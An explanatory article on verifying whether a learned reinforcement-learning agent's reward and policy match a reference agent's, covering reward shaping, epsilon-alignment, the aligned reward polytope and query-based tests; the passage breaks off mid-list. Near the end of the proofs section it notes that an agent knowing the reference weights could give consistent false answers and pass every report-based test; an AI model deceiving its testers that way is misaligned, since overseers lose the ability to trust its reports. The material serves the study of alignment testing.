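# Tests of whether a learned agent matches a reference agent's reward and policy

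## What is compared, and what counts as a match

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize a numerical reward. Someone who has trained or bought such a program may want to know whether it pursues what they want. Testing this involves two agents. The reference agent, usually a human, has the reward function that sets the standard. The learned agent, which much of the literature calls "the robot", is the one under test. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) likens the goal to a driver's test, with a short, fixed set of questions that a human could put to any agent to separate those with the right aims from the rest.

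The designer of such a test has to decide what counts as a match. Requiring the same reward function is far too strict, for reasons known since at least the 1990s, but the same behaviour in one environment is too lax a criterion.

### Rewards, policies and values

The usual model of an agent's world is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function R that gives every state a number. In one example from Brown and colleagues, the states are cells in a grid that represents a small island, and the reward is 50 for the goal cell, −1 for each land cell and −50 for each water cell. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, it might always go north from a particular cell. An agent that follows a policy produces a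 trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions.

A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. The value V^π(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The examples here use γ = 0.9 and, to keep the sums short, assume that a run ends at the goal or in the water. For an agent that heads straight for the goal, a white cell next to the goal is worth −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44, and a white cell one step further back is worth −1 + 0.9 × 44 = 38.6. The state-action value Q^π(s, a) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in s and then follows π. If the cell next to the goal also borders the water, stepping into the water from there has a Q of −1 + 0.9 × (−50) = −46. V∗(s) is the value of s under the best possible policy, and an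 optimal action is one that achieves it.

Much of the theory also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of the state. This is written R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w the reward weights. On the island, the features record only the colour of the cell, and the weights are 50 for green, −1 for white and −50 for blue. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature counts, the discounted total of each feature that the policy is expected to collect. From the cell two steps away from the goal, the direct route has a white count of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and a green count of 0.81, so its value is again 50 × 0.81 − 1.9 = 38.6. If the agent slips into the water on the last step one time in ten, the green count drops to 0.729, the blue count rises to 0.081, and the value falls to 30.5.

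This split is useful because the feature counts depend only on the world and the policy, while the weights encode all of the reference agent's preferences. Brown and colleagues consider linearity a mild assumption, since a feature can be arbitrarily complex, even the output of a neural network. They are more cautious about assuming that both agents use the same features, and they call the two assumptions together their biggest assumption.

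### Why the rewards need not be equal

Suppose the learned agent assigns rewards of 100 to the goal, −2 to land and −100 to water. These all differ from the reference agent's rewards, but each is exactly double, so every policy earns twice as much and the same policies are best.

Scaling is the obvious case. A less obvious one is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Together with scaling by some λ > 0, the new reward is

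R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

(The reward now depends on the whole transition, whereas in the island example it depended only on the state.) In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this change preserves the optimal policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

Suppose one land cell has a potential of 10, every other cell has 0, and γ = 0.9. Stepping onto the cell earns the agent an extra 9. Stepping off one step later loses it 10, which is 9 when discounted to the moment of entry. If the agent instead stays forever, it loses 1 per step, and those discounted losses also total 9. Either way, the agent gains and loses nothing overall by going there. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in general, the discounted additions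 along a trajectory of T steps sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The first term vanishes as T grows, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose.

Other kinds of bonuses can change which policy is best. A course at Brown University (2024) gives the example of a robot footballer that gets a little extra reward for reaching the ball, so it touches the ball over and over and never tries to score. Ng and colleagues proved that any transformation other than scaling and shaping can make a suboptimal policy look best unless one knows more about the environment.

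Comparing two reward functions number by number is a poor test of whether they match. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) took a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 on a single goal square and 0 elsewhere, and added shaping based on the distance to the goal. A heat map of the shaped reward was much harder to understand, although the optimal policies had not changed. When they searched for the potential that made the reward simplest, they recovered something close to the original. They also warn that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from. Two agents trained on equivalent rewards may therefore behave differently because one training run went worse than the other.

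Allowing a small numerical difference between the rewards does not help either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that R and a large multiple of R can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank all policies the same way. A tiny multiple of R and the same multiple of −R are almost identical numerically, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. Any useful reward distance (a measure of how far apart two rewards are) has to discount differences in scale before comparing the rewards.

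Skalse and Abate also showed that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by scaling, shaping and a third change, which moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action without altering its average. This third change can also assign any reward to transitions that never happen. Sharing only the optimal policies is a much looser condition. One can pick any new value for each state and then set the rewards so that only the originally optimal actions attain it. Two such rewards have the same optimal policies but may rank the other policies very differently.

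In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, its consistent reward set. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. An agent with this all-zero reward could therefore follow the reference's policy or any other, so having a reward in the set doesn't guarantee that the policies match.

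The condition therefore has to run from the learned reward to the reference reward. Brown and colleagues call an agent rational if it takes only actions that are optimal under some reward function R′. A rational agent is sure to match the reference if every policy optimal under R′ is also optimal under the reference's reward R. The converse need not hold. If the human has no preference between two equally short paths, the agent may always take the left one, but it may not be indifferent between options when the human prefers one of them. For linear rewards, the aligned reward polytope is a region of weights that meets this condition.

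### Why the same behaviour is not enough

Although rewards are hard to compare, comparing only behavior can miss differences between them. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which an agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user likes A best, then B, then C, but the agent has learned to like A best, then C, then B. Either ranking leads to A, so the agent's behavior doesn't reveal the difference while A is reachable. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

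They were criticising a common way of checking a learned reward, which is to train a policy on it and look at the results. The A, B, C agent is misaligned but passes this check, so it is a false positive. The check also gives false negatives, because a good reward will look bad if training fails to optimise it.

More data of the same kind would not fix this. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Skalse and Abate proved that, under the standard models of how behaviour follows from reward, a reward that perfectly explains an agent's behaviour can have different optimal policies from the true reward when the transition probabilities change, however slightly. In non-trivial environments, the same holds when the discount factor changes.

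### Exact alignment and ε-alignment

The definition that Brown and colleagues settled on judges behaviour, but by the reference's reward and in every state. Given the reference reward R, a learned agent with policy π is ε-aligned in an environment if

V∗(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for all states s,

with both values computed under R. Exact alignment is the case ε = 0, where the agent's policy is optimal in every state.

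Suppose an agent on the island behaves perfectly except on one cell two steps from the goal, where it takes a detour through one extra land cell. From there it earns −1 + 0.9 × 38.6 = 33.74 instead of 38.6, a loss of 4.86, so it is ε-aligned for ε = 5 but not for ε = 4. An agent that steps into the water from a single cell next to the goal loses 44 − (−46) = 90 there, so it is not ε-aligned for any ε below 90, even if it rarely visits that cell.

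The condition "for all states" matters because a policy can have the highest possible expected return and still choose badly in states it never reaches, as Skalse and Abate observe. An average over starting states would miss this. Alignment in this sense is always relative to a particular environment, so the condition rules out only some agents of the A, B, C kind. Such an agent fails if the environment contains a state from which it can reach B and C but not A, because it goes wrong there. If there is no such state, the agent counts as exactly aligned, even though it would go wrong if someone later removed A.

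A weakness of the tolerance ε is that it depends on the units of the reference agent's reward. Doubling all the rewards would leave the agent's preferences unchanged but double every loss. An ε of 5, for example, means little unless the reader also knows that reaching the goal is worth 50.

All of this assumes a single reference reward. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) instead describes the intended behaviour by a large collection of requirements, each with its own loss function, distribution of situations and threshold for acceptable loss. It measures the probability that a system violates a requirement drawn at random. In the paper's driving example, one requirement concerns how closely a car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another concerns how often it crashes in hazardous situations. Once the car imitates well enough, imitating better cannot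 make up for crashes. By the paper's simplest bound, one needs about 3,500 fresh requirements and 70,000 examples to estimate, within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how much worse a system does on new requirements than on its training requirements. Performance here is the average squared excess over the threshold. The criterion seems easier to apply to a system whose purpose nobody can write down as one reward. However, it gives up the worst-case guarantee because it averages over situations and requirements. Somebody also still has to choose the requirements well.

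### The test as a design problem

With a definition of alignment in hand, Brown and colleagues could state what a good test is. A test T is a set of queries, single questions to the learned agent. The designer wants the smallest T such that

- an agent that loses more than ε in some state passes with probability at most δ_fpr, the allowed rate of false positives;
- an agent that loses at most ε in every state fails with probability at most δ_fnr, the allowed rate of false negatives.

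Both limits are necessary because a test could, without asking any questions, avoid all false positives by failing every agent or all false negatives by passing every agent. The limits must hold for every policy in the class the test is designed for, so that one set of questions works for all of them. Reward learning, by contrast, uses questions to find one particular agent's reward. The test only has to decide whether an agent matches, so it can need far fewer questions.

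How hard the problem is depends heavily on which questions the learned agent can answer. The table illustrates the five types of question in the literature, using the island example and the answers of the agent whose weights are double those of the reference.

| Query | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | Weights on green, white and blue? | 100, −2, −100 |
| Reward samples | Reward of this land cell? | −2 |
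| State values (V and Q) | Value of the land cell next to the goal? | 88 |
| Preferences between trajectories | The short way to the goal or the long way round? | The short way |
| Actions | Which move from the cell next to the goal? | Onto the goal |

An agent can be exactly aligned with the reference agent even if all its numerical answers differ from the reference agent's by a factor of two, so a test must not count that difference as a mismatch.

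Only an agent with explicit values, one that can write down its reward or value function, can answer the numerical questions. An agent with implicit values shows them only through its choices, by preferring one trajectory to another or by acting. The reference agent's values can also be explicit or implicit, and people's are mostly implicit. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving, which an expert can demonstrate even though it may be hard to write down how the different aims trade off. Brown and colleagues were motivated by a case in which both agents' values are implicit, because the human can only compare trajectories and the policy being tested is a black box. This is also the case about which they could prove least.

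Some of the evidence on these tests comes from mathematical proofs. These cover agents that report their rewards, values or preferences, agents that only act, and distances between reward functions. The rest comes from experiments, which include simulations in small worlds, studies with human judgements, and measurements on language models and the reward models used to train them.

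## Proofs about agents that report rewards, values or preferences

The strongest guarantees cover learned agents that can report their rewards, values or preferences. Brown and colleagues proved (Theorem 1) that a tester can verify exact alignment with few questions if the agent is rational and both agents' rewards are weighted sums of the same features. The agent must report its reward weights, its rewards in chosen states, its values, or its preferences between trajectories. The proof centers on a test of the weights. The other three kinds of report are enough because a tester can use them to infer the weights, or at least which side of a boundary the weights lie on.

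A world with a single decision can illustrate the whole argument. From a starting cell, a walker can take a long route over three path cells or a short cut through one mud cell. Both routes then end. The two features are path and mud, and the starting cell has neither. The reference agent's weights for path and mud are (−1, −5). With γ = 0.9, the long route has a discounted path count of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439, and the short cut has a discounted mud count of 0.9. The reference agent therefore values the long route at −2.439 and the short cut at −4.5, so it takes the long route.

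### The consistent reward set

Which other weights would make the long route optimal? An agent with weights p for path and m for mud values the long route at 2.439p and the short cut at 0.9m. The long route is optimal for it whenever

2.439p − 0.9m ≥ 0.

On a graph with p on one axis and m on the other, the pairs that satisfy this inequality are all the points on a straight line through the origin or to one side of it. With more than two features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the region is called a half-space.

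The general case works the same way. Let Φ(s, a) be the list of expected feature counts for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The tester can compute it from the features of s and the average counts from the next state onwards:

Φ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ · (average of Φ(s′, π(s′)) over the possible next states s′).

Because values are weighted sums of feature counts, Q(s, a) = w·Φ(s, a). The policy π is optimal exactly when, in every state s, the action a that it takes is at least as good as every alternative b:

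w·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

If this condition fails in some state, switching to b there improves the policy, so π was not optimal. Conversely, if the condition holds for every state and action, π is optimal. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, a basic result of reinforcement learning. If no single departure from π helps in any state, no combination of departures helps either, because one can undo them one at a time, from last to first, without lowering the value. Each comparison of two actions therefore contributes one half-space, and the consistent reward set is the intersection of these half-spaces.

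This is the characterisation that Ng and Russell derived in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restated it with feature counts and called the set a behavioural equivalence class. When every state has its own separate reward, the condition also has a compact matrix form, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces. If a₁ is the policy's action in every state, the rewards R must satisfy

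(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

where P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the policy. Multiplying it by P_a₁ − P_a compares the states that the two actions lead to.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the set of rewards consistent with a policy depends on which actions the policy takes, not how often it takes them. A walker that takes the short cut once in a hundred trips can be optimal only if both routes are equally good for it, so its consistent reward set shrinks to the line 2.439p = 0.9m. An observer who misses that one trip would get the set badly wrong. The paper's results for unknown policies therefore assume a known minimum probability for every action the expert uses.

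When the reference agent has only one optimal policy, a match is guaranteed only if the learned weights lie in the consistent reward set. Suppose that every policy optimal under the learned reward is also optimal under the reference reward. At least one policy is optimal under the learned reward, and it must be the reference agent's policy. The learned weights therefore lie in the consistent reward set.

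But membership is not sufficient, because the set always includes the all-zero reward. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) calls this reward degenerate.

Excluding the zero reward does not solve the problem. An agent with weights (−1, −2.71) cares about path and mud but values both routes at exactly −2.439, so it may take either. By the reference agent's reward, the short cut is worse by 4.5 − 2.439 = 2.061. This is a counterexample to a proposition in Brown and Niekum, which states that any weights in the set lose nothing as long as the reward is not the same in every state. If the agent chooses evenly between equally good actions, as that paper assumes, it loses about 1.03 per trip on average. The later paper by Brown and colleagues warns about these boundary rewards. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for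 the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly object that some methods for learning rewards from behaviour return a reward that does not single out the expert's policy, which can make it useless for replicating that policy.

### The aligned reward polytope

The remedy is to replace "at least as good" by "strictly better". For every state s, every action a that is optimal for the reference agent and every action b that is not, the tester computes Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b) and writes it as one row of a matrix Δ. The learned agent, with weights w′, passes if

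Δw′ > 0

in every row. The weights that pass form the aligned reward polytope. It always contains the reference agent's own weights, because b would not be suboptimal if they failed the comparison. Lemma 1 of Brown and colleagues is that an agent with weights in this region is exactly aligned.

In the example, the agent has a choice only in the start state, so Δ has the single row (2.439, −0.9). Four agents illustrate the test.

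| Weights (path, mud) | Δw′ | Route taken | Loss to the reference agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −10) | 4.122 | Long | 0 | Pass |
| (−1, −3) | 0.261 | Long | 0 | Pass |
| (−1, −2) | −0.639 | Short cut | 2.061 | Fail |
| (0, 0) | 0 | Either | 0 or 2.061 | Fail |

The agent with weights (−2, −10) should pass, because its weights are the reference weights on another scale. The agent with (−1, −3) penalizes mud less, relative to path, than the reference does. It still passes, because the long route is better whenever mud is more than 2.71 times as bad as path.

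The proof is short if the reference agent has exactly one optimal action in every state. Call its policy π∗.

1. Take any state s, with optimal action a and some other action b. The matching row of Δw′ > 0 means that w′·Φ(s, a) > w′·Φ(s, b). Judged by its own reward, the learned agent does strictly worse if it takes b once and then follows π∗ than if it follows π∗ from the start.
2. This holds in every state, so no single departure from π∗ helps the learned agent. By the policy improvement theorem, π∗ is optimal under the learned reward.
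3. Since π∗ is optimal under the learned reward, the values in step 1 are the best that the learned agent can get after a and after b. Every b therefore falls strictly short of a, and no b is optimal for the learned agent.
4. A rational agent takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward. It must take a in every state, as the reference agent does, so it is exactly aligned.

Step 3 requires the strict inequality. With ≥ instead, b could tie with a, and step 4 would no longer imply that the agent chooses a.

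Passing is also necessary for a guaranteed match when optimal actions are unique. If every policy optimal under w′ is also optimal for the reference agent, then π∗ must be the only optimal policy under w′. Every alternative is then strictly worse under w′, so Δw′ > 0. The guarantee covers every policy that the agent's weights allow, but a particular agent can do better than its weights require. For example, an agent with weights (0, 0) that always happens to take the long route is exactly aligned by the definition, but it fails the test. This is technically a false negative, though few testers would object to rejecting such an agent.

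The test has no tolerance. The agent with weights (−1, −2) loses 2.061 at the start and nothing elsewhere, so it is ε-aligned for ε = 2.1, but it fails the test. The size of a negative score doesn't measure the loss, because the score uses the learned agent's weights and the loss uses the reference agent's. An agent with weights (−1, −2.7) fails by only 0.009 but loses the same 2.061. A tester who accepts some loss and knows the agent's weights can instead find the policies that are optimal under those weights and calculate the value of the worst one under the reference weights. This requires solving a planning problem for every new agent, whereas with Δ the tester solves one only for the reference agent and then checks each new agent with a single matrix multiplication.

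### Removing redundant rows

Δ has many rows in a realistic world. If each of 10,000 states has four actions, one of them optimal, Δ has 30,000 rows, and most of them are usually redundant.

Suppose the walker can also stand still on a path cell, which the reference agent never prefers. Standing still once on the last path cell adds 0.9 to the path count, so Δ gains the row (−0.9, 0). The same choice on the middle and first path cells adds the rows (−0.81, 0) and (−0.729, 0), since it also delays the later path cells. Suppose also that the walker can start from another cell, from which the path is one cell shorter. This start adds the row (1.71, −0.9), so the matrix now has five rows.

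Brown and Niekum prune such a matrix by first scaling every row to the same length and deleting duplicates and rows of zeros. The three rows for standing still all become (−1, 0), so only one remains. The tester then removes one row at a time and looks for weights that satisfy all the other rows but violate the missing one. This search is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. If no such weights exist, the row is redundant and stays out.

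Here the row for the shorter path goes, because

(1.71, −0.9) = (2.439, −0.9) + 0.729 · (−1, 0).

Any agent with positive scores on the two rows on the right also has a positive score on their sum. The original row (2.439, −0.9) has to stay because, without it, the agent with weights (−1, −2) would pass. That agent scores 1 on the row for standing still and −1.71 + 1.8 = 0.09 on the row for the shorter path.

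Brown and Niekum worked through a similar case with γ = 0.9 on a six-cell grid with one grey cell and an end cell in a corner. Four actions in six cells give 24 rows, which pruning reduces to two inequalities: 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 and −w₀ ≥ 0, where w₀ is the weight on white cells and w₁ the weight on the grey one. Together they mean that neither white nor grey cells give a positive reward, and that the grey cell is bad enough to justify the detour around it.

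The option of standing still makes the test more demanding. In the original world, an agent with weights (1, 1) passes with a score of 1.539. It gets reward for walking and takes the long route because it is longer, which is not the reference agent's reason. Once it can stand still, it would stay on the path forever, so it fails the test on the row (−1, 0). Both verdicts are correct, because exact alignment is relative to an environment, but a pass may reveal little about an agent in a world that offers few choices.

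### From weights to the other kinds of answer

An agent may have no weights it can report, or the tester may only be able to ask about particular states. Brown and colleagues handle these cases by reducing them to the test on weights.

A reward sample is the simplest kind of report. The answer R′(s) = w′·φ(s) is one linear equation in the k unknown weights, so k states whose features are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) determine all the weights. In the example, the tester asks for the reward of one path cell and one mud cell. A mixed cell also works. If a path cell has a reward of −1 and a cell that is half path and half mud has a reward of −2, then the mud weight must be −3. If two features always occur together in fixed proportion, the tester cannot separate their weights, but does not need to, because no row of Δ can separate them either.

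Values take a little more work. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so

R′(s) = Q′(s, a) − γ · (average of V′(s′) over the possible next states s′).

The tester can therefore compute one reward by asking one question about Q and one question about V for each possible next state. If an action can lead to at most d different states, each reward takes at most d + 1 questions, and finding all k weights requires at most k(d + 1). The example has two features and one next state per action, so it takes 2 × 2 = 4 questions. For the agent with weights (−1, −3), two answers would give a Q of −1 for leaving the last path cell and a Q of −3 for leaving the mud cell, and the other two would both give a V of 0 for the end.

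Neither bound depends on the number of states. In a world with a million cells, ten features and at most four outcomes per action, a tester needs at most 10 reward samples or 50 value queries. Comparing Q-values state by state would take millions.

Preferences between trajectories reveal less than reported rewards or values because they contain no numbers. An agent that prefers trajectory A to trajectory B reveals only that w′·(Φ_A − Φ_B) > 0, where Φ_A and Φ_B are the discounted feature counts of the two trajectories, so its weights lie in one half-space. In the example, one question is enough, because the difference in feature counts between the long route and the short cut is exactly the row (2.439, −0.9). The agent must be allowed to answer that it is indifferent, because an agent with weights (0, 0) that is forced to choose and picks at random will pass half the time.

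| Query | Number of questions | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | 1 | 1 |
| Reward samples | At most k | 2 |
| Values (V and Q) | At most k(d + 1) | 4 |
| Preferences between trajectories | One half-space each; a logarithmic number if random | 1 |

Preferences are harder to use when no pair of trajectories matches a row of Δ. This is likely where actions have random outcomes, since each row then contains averages over many trajectories. Suppose the tester in the example can only ask the agent to compare a two-cell path with the mud. An agent with weights (−1, −2) values them at −1.71 and −1.8. It gives the same answer as the reference agent, so it passes although it is misaligned. If the path has four cells instead, the agent with weights (−1, −3) values it at −3.095 and the mud at −2.7. It disagrees with the reference agent, so it fails although it is aligned.

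So agreement on preferences can be either too weak or too strong a condition. To rule out false positives, every row of Δ must be a sum of positive multiples of the differences that the tester asks about. To rule out false negatives, each of those differences must be such a sum of rows of Δ. When both conditions hold, the tester must ask about every row that remains after pruning, up to scale. Redundant rows therefore matter more here than in the test on weights, where an extra row adds only some arithmetic.

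For preferences chosen at random, the logarithmic count comes from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), a paper about learning from ranked examples of behaviour. It imagines a long list of candidate weights that conflict with at least one of the reference agent's preferences. A random preference eliminates about half of the candidates that are left, so after n preferences only a fraction 1/2ⁿ survives. To remove x percent of them, one needs

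n = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100)).

Seven random preferences remove 99% of the wrong candidates and ten remove 99.9%.

The derivation simplifies by assuming that the acceptable weights take up a tiny part of the whole space, that the supply of trajectory pairs is very large, and that the wrong candidates are spread evenly over the pairs that would eliminate them. The paper describes random sampling of such constraints as infeasible in practice and instead generates its rankings by adding noise to an imitated policy.

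A test that removes 99% of the wrong candidates can still miss the agent under test. The candidates that survive longest nearly agree with the reference agent, and an agent trained to please the reference agent is likely to be one of them. The agent with weights (−1, −2) correctly answers every question about paths of one or two cells against the mud, so asking more of these questions doesn't help. With weights, reward samples or values, the proof gives certainty under its assumptions, but with random preferences it gives only the share of wrong weights that the test would remove on average.

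An experiment in Brown and Niekum gives a reason to distrust volume as a measure of progress. They compared two ways of choosing demonstrations to teach a reward to a learner, on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. One method, due to Cakmak and Lopes, added demonstrations until the estimated volume of possible weights stopped shrinking. Even with ten million sample points per estimate, it stopped after 8.5 state-action pairs on average, and the learner then chose wrongly in 18.6% of states. The other method ensured that the demonstrations covered every half-space that mattered. It used 17.2 pairs on average and left 0.7% of actions wrong, and it took about a second, compared with nearly three hours for the first method. The experiment was about teaching rather than testing, but the same geometry applies to tests, so a small remaining volume doesn't prove that every important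 half-space has been covered.

### What happens when the reference agent is indifferent

Everything so far assumed one optimal action per state. Now add a ferry to the example, a third way to the end that crosses a single ferry cell. Let the reference agent give the ferry a weight of −2.71. Its value is 0.9 × (−2.71) = −2.439, precisely that of the long route, so both are optimal. With the features in the order path, mud, ferry, Δ has one row for each optimal action against the mud:

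- long route against mud: (2.439, −0.9, 0);
- ferry against mud: (0, −0.9, 0.9).

An agent with weights (−1, −3, −4) values the long route at −2.439, the mud at −2.7 and the ferry at −3.6. It takes the long route, which is optimal for the reference agent, so it is exactly aligned. But it scores 2.7 − 3.6 = −0.9 on the row that compares the ferry and the mud, so it fails the test, which is a false negative. The test requires the agent to prefer every optimal action to the mud, but alignment only requires that the action it takes be optimal for the reference agent.

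An agent with weights (−1, −3, −2.9) also breaks the tie, since it values the ferry at −2.61, but it passes because it still prefers the ferry to the mud. Δ has no row that compares the long route with the ferry, so the test does not require them to tie. The consistent reward set of a policy that uses both routes does require it. As Brown and Niekum note, two optimal actions in the same state produce one inequality in each direction, and together these amount to an equation. The set therefore has zero volume. The volume method in their experiment treats zero volume as zero uncertainty, which is another reason it stopped too early.

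Ties can also make the proof fail in the other direction. In the world without a ferry, suppose that after the mud cell the walker must leave through a red gate or a blue gate. The reference agent gives both gates a weight of 0, so it has no preference between them. The rows of Δ depend on what the reference agent would do after the mud. If a tester assumes that it would use each gate half the time, the single row, for path, mud, red and blue, is (2.439, −0.9, −0.405, −0.405).

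An agent with weights (−1, −5, −10, 10) scores 2.061 on this row and passes, because its dislike of red and its liking for blue cancel out. But instead of using each gate half the time, it will go through the mud and out by the blue gate, which it values at −4.5 + 8.1 = 3.6, and the reference agent loses 2.061. The pass is therefore a false positive. The proof fails at step 2 because the reference agent's policy is no longer optimal for the learned agent, which can improve on it at the gates.

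Including a row for each way of breaking the later ties fixes this. Here that means one row in which the reference agent always uses the red gate and one in which it always uses the blue. On the blue row, the agent scores 2.061 − 8.1, which is well below 0, so it fails. With all such rows included, the proof works again if it starts from whichever of the reference agent's optimal policies the learned agent rates highest. However, the number of rows can multiply with every tie.

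A tie can cause problems only when the tied options have different features. Grid worlds have many equally short routes over cells of the same colour, but these have identical feature counts, so every agent with those features is indifferent between them. Options with different features can tie because the feature weights balance exactly, or because the options differ only in features to which the reference agent gives no weight, such as the gates. An exact balance should be rare if the weights are arbitrary real numbers. A feature with zero weight is easier to imagine, since people are indifferent to many things.

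### What the proofs assume

The assumption most open to objection is that both agents' rewards are linear in the same features. Brown and colleagues reply that a feature can be as complex as the output of a neural network. This is a convincing defence of linearity, but it supports the claim of shared features less well and perhaps even weakens it, because a person has no access to a network's activations and could not easily assign a weight to each.

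Suppose the mud cell in the example has seashells on it, and the learned agent gives shells a weight of 4. The tester hasn't thought of shells, so they ask only about path and mud. The agent reports (−1, −5), scores 2.061 and passes. But the mud cell is worth −5 + 4 = −1 to the agent, so it takes the short cut.

Other queries are less prone to this problem. If the tester asks for the reward of the mud cell, the agent answers −1 and fails. Asking which route it prefers also exposes the agent, because it answers using its whole reward, including any part the tester has no name for. Reward samples can still miss the shells if there are several mud cells and the tester asks about one without shells. It is therefore worth taking a few more samples than the minimum of k. If the agents share all their features, the extra answers must agree with the weights already inferred, so any disagreement shows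 that a feature is missing.

Rationality is a strong assumption. An agent that has the reference agent's weights but takes a random wrong turn one time in ten passes the test and loses about 0.21 per trip. The definition also assumes that both agents plan for the same world with the same discount factor. An agent that reports weights of (−1, −2.9) scores 0.171 and passes. But if it plans with a discount factor of 0.99, it values the long route at −2.940 and the mud at −2.871, so it walks through the mud. The agent reported its true weights and acted rationally given its own discount factor, but Δ was calculated for an agent with a different one.

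The tester needs to know the transition probabilities to compute Δ. An inequality that Komanduru and Honorio use in their proofs implies that if every entry of Δ is within e of the truth, the score is wrong by at most e times the sum of the absolute weights. The agent with weights (−1, −3) has a score of 0.261 and a sum of 4, so errors of up to 0.065 in the entries of Δ cannot change its result. Testing an agent closer to the boundary requires a more accurate model. For the related problem of learning a reward from estimated probabilities, they found that the number of observations sufficient for success grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the expert's actions beat the alternatives, and no finite number is enough when that margin is zero.

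The reference weights must also be known, but people's values are mostly implicit. The proof about Δ shows only that an agent matches the weights (−1, −5), not that those weights were the right ones.

Finally, the tests work only if the agent answers truthfully. An agent that knows the reference weights can report them, derive matching rewards, values and preferences from them, and pass all four versions of the test even if its own reward is different. Asking for the same information in several forms exposes false answers only if they are inconsistent. To detect consistent false answers in the example, the tester would have to put the agent at the start and see which way it goes.

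## Proofs about agents that only show their actions

A tester who observes an agent's actions doesn't need to trust its reports. This approach also works for agents that have nothing to report, such as a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. But an observed action shows only what the agent did on that occasion. How much a tester can prove from such observations depends on what they may assume about the agent and how freely they can choose the situations it faces.

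### Why sampled actions cannot verify exact alignment

Suppose the walker from the previous section takes the long route 99 times in 100 and otherwise takes the short cut, which loses 2.061 by the reference agent's reward. It is not exactly aligned, but the tester will notice only if it takes the short cut during the test. The chance that it takes the long route on all n questions is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 questions, falls below 5% only at 299, and never reaches zero.

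Brown and colleagues proved (Proposition 1) that no finite number of sampled actions can verify the exact alignment of an arbitrary policy, even in a world with finitely many states and actions. Their proof considers an agent that acts at random. If the agent chooses an optimal action in some state with probability q, then n actions sampled there are all optimal with probability qⁿ, which is above zero for every n.

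More elaborate tests have the same problem. Suppose an aligned agent passes a test of n questions with probability P, and another agent copies it but slips with probability p at each answer. The copy makes no slip during the test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and then no tester could tell the two apart. It therefore passes with probability at least P(1 − p)ⁿ, even if the tester chooses each question based on earlier answers. Since p can be arbitrarily small, some misaligned agents pass almost as often as the aligned one. If the copy slips once in a million answers, the tester needs about three million questions to bring the copy's chance of passing below 5%.

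If the tester tolerates a small loss, a finite number of questions is enough, because rare mistakes reduce the reward only slightly. The walker that errs 1% of the time loses only about 0.02 per trip. If the tolerance ε is 0.1, a walker counts as misaligned only if it errs more than 4.85% of the time, and such a walker has less than a 5% chance of answering 61 questions without a mistake. However, a test that fails an agent for a single mistake can reject agents within the tolerance. The walker that errs 1% of the time would fail the 61-question test 46% of the time. To keep both kinds of error rare, the tester has to ask more questions and allow a few wrong answers.

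These numbers are for one state. A misaligned agent may err in only one of 10,000 states, and the tester doesn't know which, so asking 299 questions in each state would take almost three million answers.

If the tester can see the full action probabilities, the walker fails at once, because its answer is "long route 99%, short cut 1%". In a finite world, the tester asks for these probabilities in every state and checks that each action with a probability above zero is optimal under the reference reward. With 10,000 states, 10,000 answers are enough to determine whether the agent is exactly aligned. They also determine whether it is ε-aligned, because the tester can use them to calculate the agent's value in every state by solving a system of linear equations. One sampled action per state also works if the tester knows that the agent always takes the same action in a given state. In a world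 with continuous states, such as positions on a road, the tester cannot ask about every state.

### Searching for the best test states

A tester who cannot ask everywhere would like to find the smallest set of states that exposes every misaligned agent. Brown and colleagues describe a direct search for such a set:

1. Collect a large number of reward functions, compute the policies that are optimal under them, and keep those that lose more than ε by the reference reward.
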